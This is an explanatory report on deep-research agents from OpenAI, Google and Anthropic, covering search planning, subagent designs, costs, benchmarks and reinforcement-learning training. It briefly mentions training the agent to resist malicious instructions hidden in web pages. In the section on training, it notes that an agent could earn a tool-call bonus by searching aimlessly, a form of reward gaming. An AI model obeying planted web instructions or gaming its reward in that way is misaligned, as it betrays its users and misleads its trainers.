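# Deep-research agents from the major AI developers: how they plan, find literature and draft research proposals

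## What is a deep-research agent, and who makes them?

A deep-research agent is a product in which a language model takes a user's question, searches for and reads many sources by itself, then writes a report with citations. The report is several pages long and takes between a few minutes and an hour to produce. The best-known agents are ChatGPT deep research from OpenAI, Gemini Deep Research from Google and Research in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Google launched the first of these in December 2024, and the other two companies followed within about four months. The makers advertise them for market analysis, background checks on companies and literature reviews. Some users also ask them to propose new studies, which is harder. Scientific pipelines, which pass a problem through fixed stages handled by specialised agents, are a separate type of system.

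### Language models, tokens and tool calls

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word, and companies bill by the token. The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. It holds the user's question, what the model has written so far and any documents added by the user or the software. Text outside the window can affect what the model writes next only if it influenced the internal numbers during training.

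A language model by itself only produces text, so it uses tool calls to search, open web pages or run code. In a tool call, the model writes a short request in a fixed format, such as a five-keyword search. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the results to the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that makes these calls in a loop, using each result to choose the next request, until it stops calling tools and writes its answer.

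### Three ways to answer a question

Suppose someone asks whether teenagers get better grades when school starts later in the morning.

A model can answer from memory, without tools. It replies in seconds and is often right on subjects that many people have written about. But it can draw only on its training texts, and its sentences can't be traced to particular sources. If it makes up a study, nothing in the process catches the error.

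A model with a search tool can send one query, such as "school start times grades", and write its answer from the results. The user gets links to check, but the quality of the answer depends on that single query. If the top results are newspaper articles about tired pupils, the answer will mostly be about sleep rather than grades.

When an agent searches and reads repeatedly, its first query might turn up a review article that mentions a school district that moved its start time by an hour. A second query looks for the district's own evaluation. That evaluation covers attendance but not grades, so a third query looks for exam results from the same years. The second and third queries could not have been written at the start, because they depend on what the agent read along the way. Anthropic's help page *Use research on Claude* describes searches that "build on each other" in this way. Google's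 developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, contrasts an ordinary model, which generates and outputs, with the agent, which plans, searches, reads and iterates before it outputs.

The distinction between running one search and running many is less sharp in practice than in theory. Anthropic recommends Research for jobs that need as few as five tool calls over one to three minutes. As early as May 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who documents new AI products on his blog, noted that Claude's ordinary web search had gained "light Research" and now adjusted its depth to the question. More searching isn't always better. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* sends users with quick factual questions to plain search. *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*, a news report from The Decoder, argues that longer texts carry more risk of mistakes and that a few targeted searches with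 a strong reasoning model are often more reliable in everyday use. This is a journalist's judgement without measurements behind it, but the first claim is hard to dispute because any added sentence may contain an error.

### Two meanings of "research plan"

Google and OpenAI use "research plan" for the agent's own list of what to look up. Citron (2024) used it that way in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, which announced Google's first version, and OpenAI's help page does the same. A scientist is more likely to take the phrase to mean a document that proposes a new study to a funder or supervisor. The two need separate names. The agent's list can be called a "search plan", a term already used in *Deep Research*, the documentation for a rival product from the French company Mistral. The document proposing a study can be called a "research proposal".

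On the subject of school hours, a search plan could read:

- Find reviews since 2015 on school start times and grades.
- Find districts that changed their hours and published an evaluation.
- Look for objections, such as the cost of buses and lost time for sport.
- Compare the reported effects on sleep, attendance and grades.

A research proposal on the same subject could read:

> The research question is whether moving the first bell from 7:45 to 8:45 raises tenth-grade mathematics scores. The hypothesis is that it does, mainly because pupils sleep longer on school nights. The researchers would recruit 40 schools, randomly choose 20 to start later for one school year, give all pupils the same test in June, and have a sample of pupils wear sleep trackers. They would need agreements with the districts, new bus contracts, 400 trackers and a statistician. They expect a small gain in scores,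 largest in the schools where sleep lengthened most. A gain without longer sleep would count against the hypothesis.

The agent completes its search plan by looking everything up, and then reports what other people found. A reader can judge the plan by whether it points to the right places. The proposal commits someone to months of work whose result nobody knows yet, so a reader has to ask whether anyone has done the study before, whether it is feasible, and whether the result would matter.

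A search plan and a research proposal are easy to confuse because one session can produce both. When a user asks for a proposal about school hours, the agent draws up a search plan, carries it out, and delivers the proposal as its final report. Praise for ChatGPT's "research plan" could then refer to either document, and an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

### From Google's first version to Deep Research Max

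Google released its first version of Deep Research on 11 December 2024 to Gemini Advanced subscribers, in English only. It ran on the Gemini 1.5 Pro model. As with today's products, the user approved or changed a search plan, and the agent then searched in rounds for a few minutes and wrote a report with links. Google later moved the feature to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model that spent more time planning its steps. According to Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, the new model was also cheap enough to run that Google could offer the feature to far more people.

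OpenAI announced its own agent in *Introducing deep research* (2025) on 2 February 2025, offering it first to Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), a safety document published three weeks later, identified the model as an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, optimised for browsing. The agent could also read the user's files and analyse data by writing and running Python code. Anthropic added Research to Claude on 15 April 2025. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) describes it as a search across both the web and the user's Google Workspace (mail, calendar and documents).

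On 11 December 2025, a year after first launching Deep Research, Google let outside developers build a Deep Research agent into their own software. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's deep research ran on o3 and the smaller o4-mini until February 2026, when it switched to GPT-5.2. That month OpenAI also began letting users restrict a search to websites they name, edit the search plan before the run and change direction during it (*Updates to deep research*, release note, 10 February 2026).

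On 21 April 2026, Google replaced its deep-research agent for developers with two new ones, Deep Research and Deep Research Max, both built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes Deep Research as the faster and cheaper of the two, for use while a person waits. Deep Research Max uses more computation to search and refine the report, and suits jobs that run overnight. Both can query private databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside data, and developers can turn off access to the open web.

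Perplexity, Microsoft and Mistral also sell deep-research agents. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) includes Perplexity's Research mode alongside the three above. *Deep Research w ChatGPT teraz z modelem GPT-5.2 i potężniejszymi funkcjami*, from the Polish technology site CentrumXP, likens Microsoft's Copilot mode to ChatGPT's.

### What the products run on in late 2026

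| Product | Model | What it can read | Access and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | OpenAI states only "the latest models"; users may pick an older one | Web or chosen sites, uploaded files, connected apps (reading only) | Allowance depends on the subscription; user can edit the search plan |
| Gemini Deep Research (app) | Google named Gemini 3 in mid-2026 | Web, uploaded files and, if the user agrees, Gmail, Drive and Chat | 150 countries, over 45 languages; user can edit the search plan |
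| Deep Research and Deep Research Max (for developers) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Haas and Tadepalli announced in April | Web, files, private data sources | Pay per use; plan review is off unless the developer switches it on |
| Claude Research | Anthropic names none | Web, plus Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs when connected | Paid plans only; web search must be on |

In September 2026, OpenAI added its deep-research agent to ChatGPT Work and to Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI, the agent presents its findings there as an editable document, or as a presentation or spreadsheet if the user asks for one.

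On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated the December 2025 version of its Deep Research agent, set its shutdown for 23 October and directed developers to the two April versions, which are still current. Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October, and its documentation uses that model in an example of asking follow-up questions about a finished report, but the agents keep their April names. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, off-peak scheduling became generally available for the Deep Research agent and others on 16 November, at half the usual price for the model's work. Mistral is withdrawing the chat tab that housed its Deep Research and offers a "skill" of the same name in its Work product.

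OpenAI's help page, current to late November, doesn't show whether the company changed models during those months. It mentions only "the latest models", a description that would still be accurate after any number of replacements. Anthropic's help page has the same gap.

### What the makers disclose about the inner workings

Google has published the most detailed description on its product pages, though it covers the first version. The company trained Gemini models to break a question into sub-tasks and work out which can run at the same time and which must wait for others. After each step, the model reviews what it has gathered, looks for gaps and contradictions, and chooses the next step, balancing thoroughness against the computing required and how long the user must wait. A task manager keeps a record of progress shared by the planning model and the models that carry out the sub-tasks,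 so one failed call doesn't force the job to restart, and the user can switch off the computer while it runs. Once the model has enough material, it writes the report and criticises its own draft in several passes.

According to Google, the first version handled long sessions by combining Gemini's context window with retrieval-augmented generation. The window held one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words. Retrieval-augmented generation uses software to store text outside the window and fetch the relevant passages when the model needs them. Together these let the agent work through hundreds of pages and still answer questions about them afterwards.

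Google has disclosed much less about the later versions. Haas and Basu Mallick mention "multi-step reinforcement learning for search". In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and engineers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. They add that the training aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are statements unsupported by anything the agent retrieved. They do not describe the training tasks or how Google scored them. OpenAI's system card covers safety in more detail than how the agent was built. OpenAI rated the agent "medium" in each of four risk categories, including cybersecurity, and trained the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In a 2025 account of Research, Anthropic's engineers describe a lead agent that divides the question among subagents, which search in parallel. The help page for users covers none of this.

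None of the three companies publishes its training tasks or the rules its search tool uses to rank pages. This makes it harder to find out why an agent missed a paper, because the cause could be the model's query, the ranking of the results or a page the tool could not open. Users can see some details of individual runs. OpenAI lists the sources used and provides a history of the agent's activity, and Google can show summaries of the model's reasoning if developers switch them on. These details are useful for checking a report, but the companies select them from a longer record.

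The performance claims also need care. Google advertised its first version as saving hours. According to a footnote in Citron's announcement, Google based this on an estimate of how long a person would take to read everything the agent browsed, compared with the time the agent takes to write a report. People skim and close most tabs within seconds, so this comparison overstates the time saved. In April 2026 Google reported its new agents' win rates against the December version, but these came from an internal expert evaluation that outsiders can't repeat. DeepSearchQA, a test of 900 web-research tasks that Google released with the December agent, is more useful because other researchers can run the tasks on any system.

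Repeating a test on the same system later can be hard because developers change the models behind their agents. ChatGPT deep research ran on o3 or o4-mini in the summer of 2025 and on GPT-5.2 in March 2026, and OpenAI's page doesn't name the model it runs on this autumn. Google puts a month and year in the names of its developer agents, so a result can be tied to a known version, but the December 2025 version was available for only a little over ten months.

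## How does the agent plan and run its search?

The companies document the start of a deep-research agent's search, when it agrees on a plan with the user, much better than the end, when it decides it has read enough.

### Agreeing on a plan

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT the earlier question about school hours. Before it searches, OpenAI's agent may ask questions to confirm the user's goal, such as which country the user has in mind or whether attendance matters as well as grades. It then shows its search plan for the user to edit. The user can limit the search to chosen sites, or give those sites extra weight while the agent still searches the rest of the web, and can change the sources during the run.

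For developers, Google splits planning into three steps: request, refine and approve. To request a plan, the developer turns on a setting called collaborative planning, and the agent returns a search plan instead of a report. To refine the plan, the developer replies with changes and leaves the setting on, and can do this several times. Google's example starts with research on TPUs, the company's AI chips, and then asks for more on competing hardware and less on history. To approve the plan, the developer replies with the setting turned off, and the research begins. The setting is off by default, so a program that sends only a question gets a finished report without anyone seeing a plan.

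Reviewing the plan is worthwhile because it takes a minute, while a run on a misunderstood question wastes perhaps twenty minutes and a few dollars. The review works best for catching errors of scope, such as a plan that covers primary schools when the question was about teenagers. It is a much weaker check on completeness, because the user approves the plan before anyone has read anything, and a newcomer to the subject won't notice that a topic they have never heard of is missing. OpenAI and Google both encourage users to review the plan, but neither gives figures on how much the edits improve the reports.

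### Searching, reading and stopping

Haas and Basu Mallick describe an agent that identifies gaps in what it has read and searches again. To identify a gap, the model writes reasoning text between tool calls, comparing the results with the question and drafting the next query. Anthropic's 2025 account of Research, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes agents that do this after each set of tool results. The model is unlikely to notice a gap this way if neither the question nor any retrieved page hints at it. For example, if every page about school hours discusses only sleep and buses, nothing prompts the model to ask what happens to parents' working days.

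It is less clear how agents decide when to stop. Google lets its agent judge how much searching and reading a request needs, with a hard limit of 60 minutes, and expects most runs to finish within 20. Some of Anthropic's early agents kept searching after they had enough results, and others searched at length for sources that didn't exist. Readers are less likely to notice when an agent stops too soon, because a report with a missing branch looks as finished as any other. Google advises developers to tell the agent how to handle missing data, for example by instructing it to state that 2025 figures are projections or unavailable, instead of estimating them, if it can't find them.

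### What a run costs

Google publishes estimates for both of its developer agents, which makes it possible to see roughly what happens inside a run.

| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Google's example of a task | A typical query needing moderate analysis | A deep competitive analysis or extensive due diligence |
| Searches | About 80 | Up to about 160 |
| Input tokens | About 250,000 | Up to about 900,000 |
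| Share of input cached | 50–70% | 50–70% |
| Output tokens | About 60,000 | Up to about 80,000 |
| Estimated price | $1–3 | $3–7 |

Input tokens are everything the model receives: its instructions, the search results, and its own earlier steps, which the software sends again with each new call. Cached input is text the model has already processed, and Google bills it at a lower rate. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

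If 50 to 70% of the input is cached, a typical Deep Research run takes in 75,000 to 125,000 tokens of new text, or 900 to 1,600 per search. A journal article can easily run to 10,000 tokens, so for most searches the model must be reading extracts or abstracts, and whole papers can make up only a small part of what it reads. Max makes twice as many searches and, on the same assumption, takes in 270,000 to 450,000 tokens of new text, or 1,700 to 2,800 per search, which is nearly twice as much as in a typical Deep Research run.

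The output grows by only a third, and most of the extra money for Max pays for the model's reading. Sixty thousand tokens is about 45,000 words, many times the length of a finished report, so most of the output is reasoning, queries and drafts that the user never reads.

It is less clear how much better the report gets for that money. Haas and Tadepalli write that Max consults significantly more sources than the December 2025 agent and picks up nuances that the earlier agent missed. The benchmark scores have also risen. The December agent scored 66.1% on DeepSearchQA and 59.2% on BrowseComp, a set of more than 1,000 questions from OpenAI whose answers are hard to find on the web. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives 85.9 on BrowseComp for the model behind the April agents. LLM Reference's *Gemini Deep Research Max Preview*, a transcription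 of Google's chart, lists Max at 93.3 on DeepSearchQA. The chart does not label its metric, so 66.1 and 93.3 may not be directly comparable.

Google changed the model and the budget together, so its scores show that the April agents beat the December one but don't show much about what a developer gets by choosing Max over the ordinary April agent. The price estimates don't settle this either, because they describe different tasks. Running both April agents on the same questions would give a direct comparison. Google's comparison with its rivals is also weak. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* points out that Google compared its agent with GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI had not tuned for deep research, and apparently left out GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores up to 89.3% on BrowseComp by OpenAI's count.

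### A lead agent and its subagents

A single agent that reads for long enough fills its context window. Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2025 that their system addresses this by spreading the reading over several windows. The lead agent first thinks through its approach and saves its search plan to memory outside its window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise be lost.

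The lead agent then creates subagents and writes each one a brief. For the school question, one brief might ask for a list of districts that moved their start times and published an evaluation, with the effect on grades in each, and tell the subagent not to cover the sleep studies. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Each subagent searches in its own context window, assesses the results, and sends back only its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy. Otherwise, it stops searching and hands everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

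A subagent may read dozens of pages and return one, which Anthropic calls compression. This lets the lead agent cover far more material than it could read itself, but it works only from the subagents' notes. If a subagent misreads a table, the lead agent sees only the misreading.

In the first versions, some agents created 50 subagents for a simple query, and some distracted each other with constant updates. Given a short brief such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The agents also tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results.

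Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the prompts. The engineers told the agents to begin with short, broad queries and narrow them down, and they gave the lead agent explicit rules for effort:

- Simple fact-finding takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison might take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.
- Complex research might use more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

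A comparison under these rules therefore takes between 20 and 60 tool calls, fewer than the 80 searches in Google's typical run. The rules are plain-language instructions, so the model may not follow them. The engineers also warn that small changes to the lead agent can change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

Running searches in parallel also saves time. Anthropic's early agents ran their searches one after another. Starting three to five subagents at once, and letting each make three or more tool calls at once, cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The lead agent still had to wait for the whole set of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they ran, so one slow search held up everything. In *Self-Manager* (2026), the lead agent keeps working while its subagents run. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level report tasks, the system beat versions of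 itself in which the lead agent had to wait or could run only one subagent at a time, though some of those versions came close.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the work happens in parallel. It divides the total number of tool calls in a run by the length of the longest unavoidable chain. That chain consists of the lead agent's own calls plus, for each set of subagents, the calls of the one that made the most. If the lead agent makes 10 calls and sends out three subagents that make 12, 15 and 40, the total is 77 calls, the longest chain is 10 + 40 = 50, and the speedup is 1.54. Adding a fourth subagent that made 12 calls would raise the speedup without finishing the job any sooner. Across the models tested, the speedup ranged from 1.39 to 1.71. That is modest next to Anthropic's 90%, but the two are hard to compare because the paper counts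 steps rather than minutes and Anthropic gives its best case.

### More agents, or just more tokens?

Anthropic reported that a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched them one by one and failed. This task is close to ideal for dividing up because finding one company's board doesn't help find another's.

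Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so adding subagents roughly quadruples token use. It gives neither token counts nor absolute scores for the comparison behind the 90.2% relative gain. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, its engineers found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and that token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. They conclude that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. All of these are internal results on models from 2025.

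So would a single agent with the same budget do as well? Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that in principle it should do at least as well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that the agents in a team pass to one another. If the team produces *M* from *C*, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

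where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A summary can't hold more information about the answer than the text it summarises. It follows that the best possible guess from *C* is wrong no more often than the best possible guess from *M*.

Real models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing *C* with a degraded version, the part that the model can use. The inequality does not rank this degraded context against *M*, so a team can outperform a single agent whose context window is long or noisy enough.

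Their experiments fit the theory. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens, on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, averaged over four models and two question sets, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly. The best kind of team, in which two agents debate, answered 38.0% correctly. The teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With more tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

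The result is a poor guide to web research, though, because subagents that search the web read pages that would never have fitted in the lead agent's window. Their messages therefore come from a larger body of text than *C*, and the inequality no longer applies. Tran and Kiela's agents also did no searching and only reasoned over a question.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, came closer to the real task. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On one of them, BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, the single agent solved 31.8% of the tasks. A centralised team, in which one agent directs the others much as Anthropic's lead agent does, did 0.2% better in relative terms, which is effectively no improvement. Agents that discussed the problem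 among themselves did 9.2% better. Agents that worked separately and had their answers joined together did 35% worse, because no agent caught the others' errors.

Results on the other benchmarks varied far more. On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70%. The execution traces show that this was because teams created unnecessary subtasks. Crafting one kind of wall takes a single agent three steps, but the team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory check and a third the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary.

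*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) questions how equal the budgets in that study were. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, but apparently set no token limit on each run, and the centralised team took 27.7 turns on average against 7.2 for the single agent. Any advantage from this would have gone to the team, so the flat result on web browsing looks, if anything, worse for teams. The more serious limitation is that the runs were short, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens against 60,000 output tokens in Google's typical run, and a single agent is least likely to run out of context on short runs.

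Wu and colleagues tested longer runs on newer models. They ran each model on BrowseComp with and without subagents, under the same budget.

| Model | One agent | With subagents | Tokens per question with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | 277,300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | 350,100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | 401,700 |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% | 330,700 |
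| Ling-3-Flash after training to delegate | 66.5% | 73.5% | 336,900 |

The stronger models gained six to nine points, and the weakest lost one point until the researchers trained it to delegate. These gains contradict a rule of thumb from Kim and colleagues, who found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than 45% of the tasks. The single agents in the table all scored well above 45%.

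Delegation is wasteful even when it helps. In these tests, a model judge with access to the correct answers rated 27% of the reports from Ling-3-Flash's subagents as helpful and 13% as harmful before the reinforcement learning, and 32% and 10% afterwards. Most reports made no clear difference, though the judge's instructions to answer "neutral" when in doubt inflate that share.

In the table, Wu and colleagues report token use only for the runs with subagents. The shared budget is an upper limit, and a single agent may stop long before reaching it if its context window fills up. If that happened, the subagents did better partly because they used more tokens, as Anthropic's engineers would predict. The effect of dividing the work is then hard to separate from the effect of using more tokens, because dividing the work lets the system use more.

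Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, do report tokens for both sides, and they also explain when dividing a job should help. They draw a run as a graph in which each step points to the later steps that depend on it. A bridge edge is a link whose removal would split the graph into separate pieces. A subagent can take one part of a job and hand over a single result if that part connects to the rest through a bridge edge, but not if the parts connect at many points.

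The saving comes from rereading less. An agent receives its whole history again at each step, so if every step adds one page, a run of 20 steps rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 pages. Two runs of ten steps joined by one bridge edge reread 45 pages each. At each of its ten steps, the second run also rereads the one page handed over from the first, which brings the total to 100 pages.

That calculation assumes that the right way to divide the work is known in advance, but in practice the agent has to guess. Yuan and colleagues built a system that divides the work as it goes, using at most four agents, and tested it on Deep Research Bench II, which scores reports against rubrics taken from expert reports. It scored 55.23 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 51.49 for a single agent, and 55.67 on GPT-5.6 Luna, against 52.75. Input tokens fell by 2% and 4%, but output tokens nearly tripled, from 7 million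 to 20 million over the whole benchmark on DeepSeek and from 9 million to 25 million on Luna. One of the other subagent designs scored below the single agent on both models. On command-line tasks, where each step depends closely on the last, every subagent design did worse than the single agent. Allowing more than a handful of agents, or letting subagents create subagents, did not reliably help.

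These tests suggest that dividing the work among agents improves web research results by a few points, rather than nearly doubling them as Anthropic reported in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 83.73% on BrowseComp for the best single agent and 86.57% for the multi-agent version. BrowseComp is a different test from the internal evaluation behind the 2025 result, so the gap hasn't necessarily shrunk, but a better single agent does leave less for subagents to add. By January 2026, Anthropic was telling customers in *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) that single agents handle most enterprise workflows effectively.

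### Plans that change during the run

Subagents working side by side can't learn from each other's discoveries. If the one reading district evaluations finds that most districts also shortened the school day, the one collecting exam results would benefit from knowing it at once. Prateek (2026), in *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover*, calls this siloed knowledge and proposes working in sequence instead. His system keeps every query and answer in one shared record. It goes through seven steps:

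1. A planning agent writes the search plan.
2. A search agent reads the plan and the record and writes one query.
3. Three copies of the model, with different settings for randomness, answer the query from the same web results, and the system merges their answers and adds the result to the record.
4. The planning agent reads the record and considers whether the plan needs changing.
5. It changes the plan if so.
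6. It estimates how much of the research is complete. Below 90%, the system goes back to the second step, unless it has used up its permitted number of rounds.
7. A writing agent produces the report in one go from the plan and the record.

The 90% threshold is an unusually explicit stopping rule, but the model estimates its own progress, so the estimate will not account for any branch of the subject that the model has overlooked.

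The system, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.21 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 45 for Claude's Research and 40.46 for Perplexity's. Prateek takes this as support for sequential over parallel research, but the leaderboard hardly supports that conclusion. Its entries use different models and search tools, and any of these differences could explain the 1.2-point lead over Claude's Research. Google's own deep-research agent, also running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.71.

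*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) introduces a fairer test and a plan that allows both parallel work and revision. The plan is a directed acyclic graph, a set of subtasks joined by one-way links with no loops. A link from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first one's result, so subtasks with no links between them can run at the same time. Many research systems use such graphs, but they usually draw the whole graph before searching and repair it when something fails. Liu and colleagues object that this commits the agent to a plan most firmly when it has the least information.

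DAGent starts with an empty graph and adds one batch of subtasks at a time. For the school question, the first batch might look for reviews and for districts that changed their hours. Each subtask returns a short note containing its answer, a brief explanation, the main steps, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a list of doubts. The lead agent then marks each subtask as a success, uncertain or not found. It adds a new attempt with a different search strategy for each uncertain or not-found subtask, up to three attempts in all, and then continues with the evidence it has. The next batch depends on the results, so if only two districts turn out to have measured grades, the agent can plan a subtask on each. The run ends when the lead agent schedules the subtask that writes the answer, which must be alone in its batch so that all the evidence is collected first.

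To isolate the effect of planning, Liu and colleagues ran the same system on the same model, Qwen3-32B, with three ways of making the plan. They tested each on three sets of questions: BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA (general assistant tasks) and xbench-DeepSearch (research questions in Chinese). Averaged over the three sets, the growing plan scored 55.9%, a complete plan with repairs 51.2%, and a complete plan without repairs 43.7%. Out of 353 questions in total, they got 193, 176 and 149 right. The growing plan and the repaired one were 17 questions apart on a single run of each, so chance could explain part of that gap. Chance is much less likely to explain the 44-question gap between the growing plan and the unrepaired one.

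Drawing the whole graph first also used 18 to 40% more tokens and took 23 to 35% longer than the growing plan, largely because it launched subtasks whose results never reached the final answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, 40% of its subtasks were wasted in this way, compared with 25% for the growing plan.

In DAGent, how notes are passed between subtasks matters almost as much as planning. Each subtask receives only the short notes of the subtasks it depends on, and it can retrieve the full record of one of them if a detail is missing. Agents used that option in 22% of the BrowseComp-Plus tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed the rule about which notes a subtask receives, the average score fell by 10.4 points, compared with 12.2 points when they fixed the plan in advance. Some of the apparent benefit of good planning may therefore come from good note-keeping.

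Revising a plan also helped agents in a neighbouring field. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents succeeded on 25.0% of tasks with no plan, and on only 27.8% with a plan that the manager agent could not change. Success rose to 47.2% with up to five revisions and to 58.3% with up to ten.

An agent that followed the user-approved plan exactly would be working from an unrepaired plan, the kind that performed worst in Liu and colleagues' test. Google's first version reviewed its material after every step, and Anthropic's lead agent can change its strategy between rounds of subagents, so in those systems the plan is a starting point. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify how far the agent may depart from an approved plan. A user who added a line on bus costs can check the activity history to see whether the agent searched for them.

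## How are the models trained to do research?

Anthropic's engineers corrected many of their agents' unwanted behaviors by rewriting the prompts. Developers can also train better behavior into the model itself through reinforcement learning on research tasks, as Google and OpenAI do. OpenAI has explained its reasons in some detail. Most of the details of how the training works come from open systems, whose developers publish their methods.

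### One round of training

Reinforcement learning for search works best on questions that are hard to answer and easy to check. An invented example is "Which school district moved its first bell by an hour, paid a university to evaluate the change, and reversed it within three years?" Finding the district could take forty searches, but checking the answer only means comparing two names. One round of training on this question has four steps:

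1. The engineers give the model the question and keep the answer hidden.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, say eight. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts use different queries and read different pages.
3. A program or a model judge compares each final answer with the hidden one and gives it 1 or 0.
4. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the queries and reasoning of the better attempts become slightly more likely and those of the worse ones less likely.

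Suppose three of the eight attempts name the right district, so the average score is 0.375. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.48 here. Each successful attempt then counts for +1.29 and each failed one for −0.77. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model can answer only some of the time.

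The score covers the whole attempt, so if a successful attempt contained one decisive search and thirty pointless ones, training makes all thirty-one more likely. Useful habits turn up more often in successful attempts, but this difference becomes clear only over many thousands of attempts.

During training, Search-R1, an open system from 2025, gave credit only for exact matches, according to *ActiveMem* (2026), so a correct answer in different words scored zero. *Iris* (2026) describes a more forgiving check, in which a model with 397 billion parameters reads the answer and judges it right or wrong. The same model also summarises web pages for the agent during training.

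A score for the answer alone gives no direct credit for persistence, either. An agent that gives up after five searches and one that fails after fifty both get zero. In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained agents with a search tool that often missed the right page if the query used the wrong name or keyword, so agents needed many new queries to find it. They added a capped bonus for tool calls and gave it only when the answer had earned some reward. Without that condition, an agent could collect the bonus by searching aimlessly.

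### What OpenAI has disclosed

According to OpenAI's February 2025 system card, the company created new browsing datasets for deep research and used reinforcement learning on them to teach the model to browse, use its other tools and combine what it finds. Some tasks had a known answer that software could check. Others were more open-ended and came with rubrics, or lists of separate criteria. A reasoning model graded the responses against the answers or the rubrics.

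Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* is an interview with Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led Deep Research, three weeks after its launch. Fulford said that OpenAI had already succeeded in training models to reason before answering, mainly in mathematics and science, and the team wanted to apply the same methods to longer, more practical tasks. Many people's work involves a lot of online research and judging between sources, so the team started with browsing.

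"End-to-end" means that OpenAI trains one model on the whole task, from the request to the finished answer. Tobin said that his previous company instead built agents by drawing a graph of operations and having a language model make the decisions at some points in it. This produced a prototype quickly but failed in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation and the models had never been trained to make those particular decisions. He summed up the case for training as "you get what you optimize for". Fulford still saw a place for hand-written steps in predictable workflows, and Tobin saw one in enforcing hard rules, such as keeping a model out of a certain database.

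Tobin's argument is plausible, but neither he nor Fulford gave a measurement comparing the trained model with a scripted one built on the same o3 model. Fulford attributed much of the agent's analytical ability to o3 itself. Tobin thought that high-quality data was one of the hidden keys to success, but OpenAI has not published how many tasks it used, who wrote them, what share had checkable answers, or who wrote the rubrics. It may also have changed its method since. *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access and had built a stand-in web.

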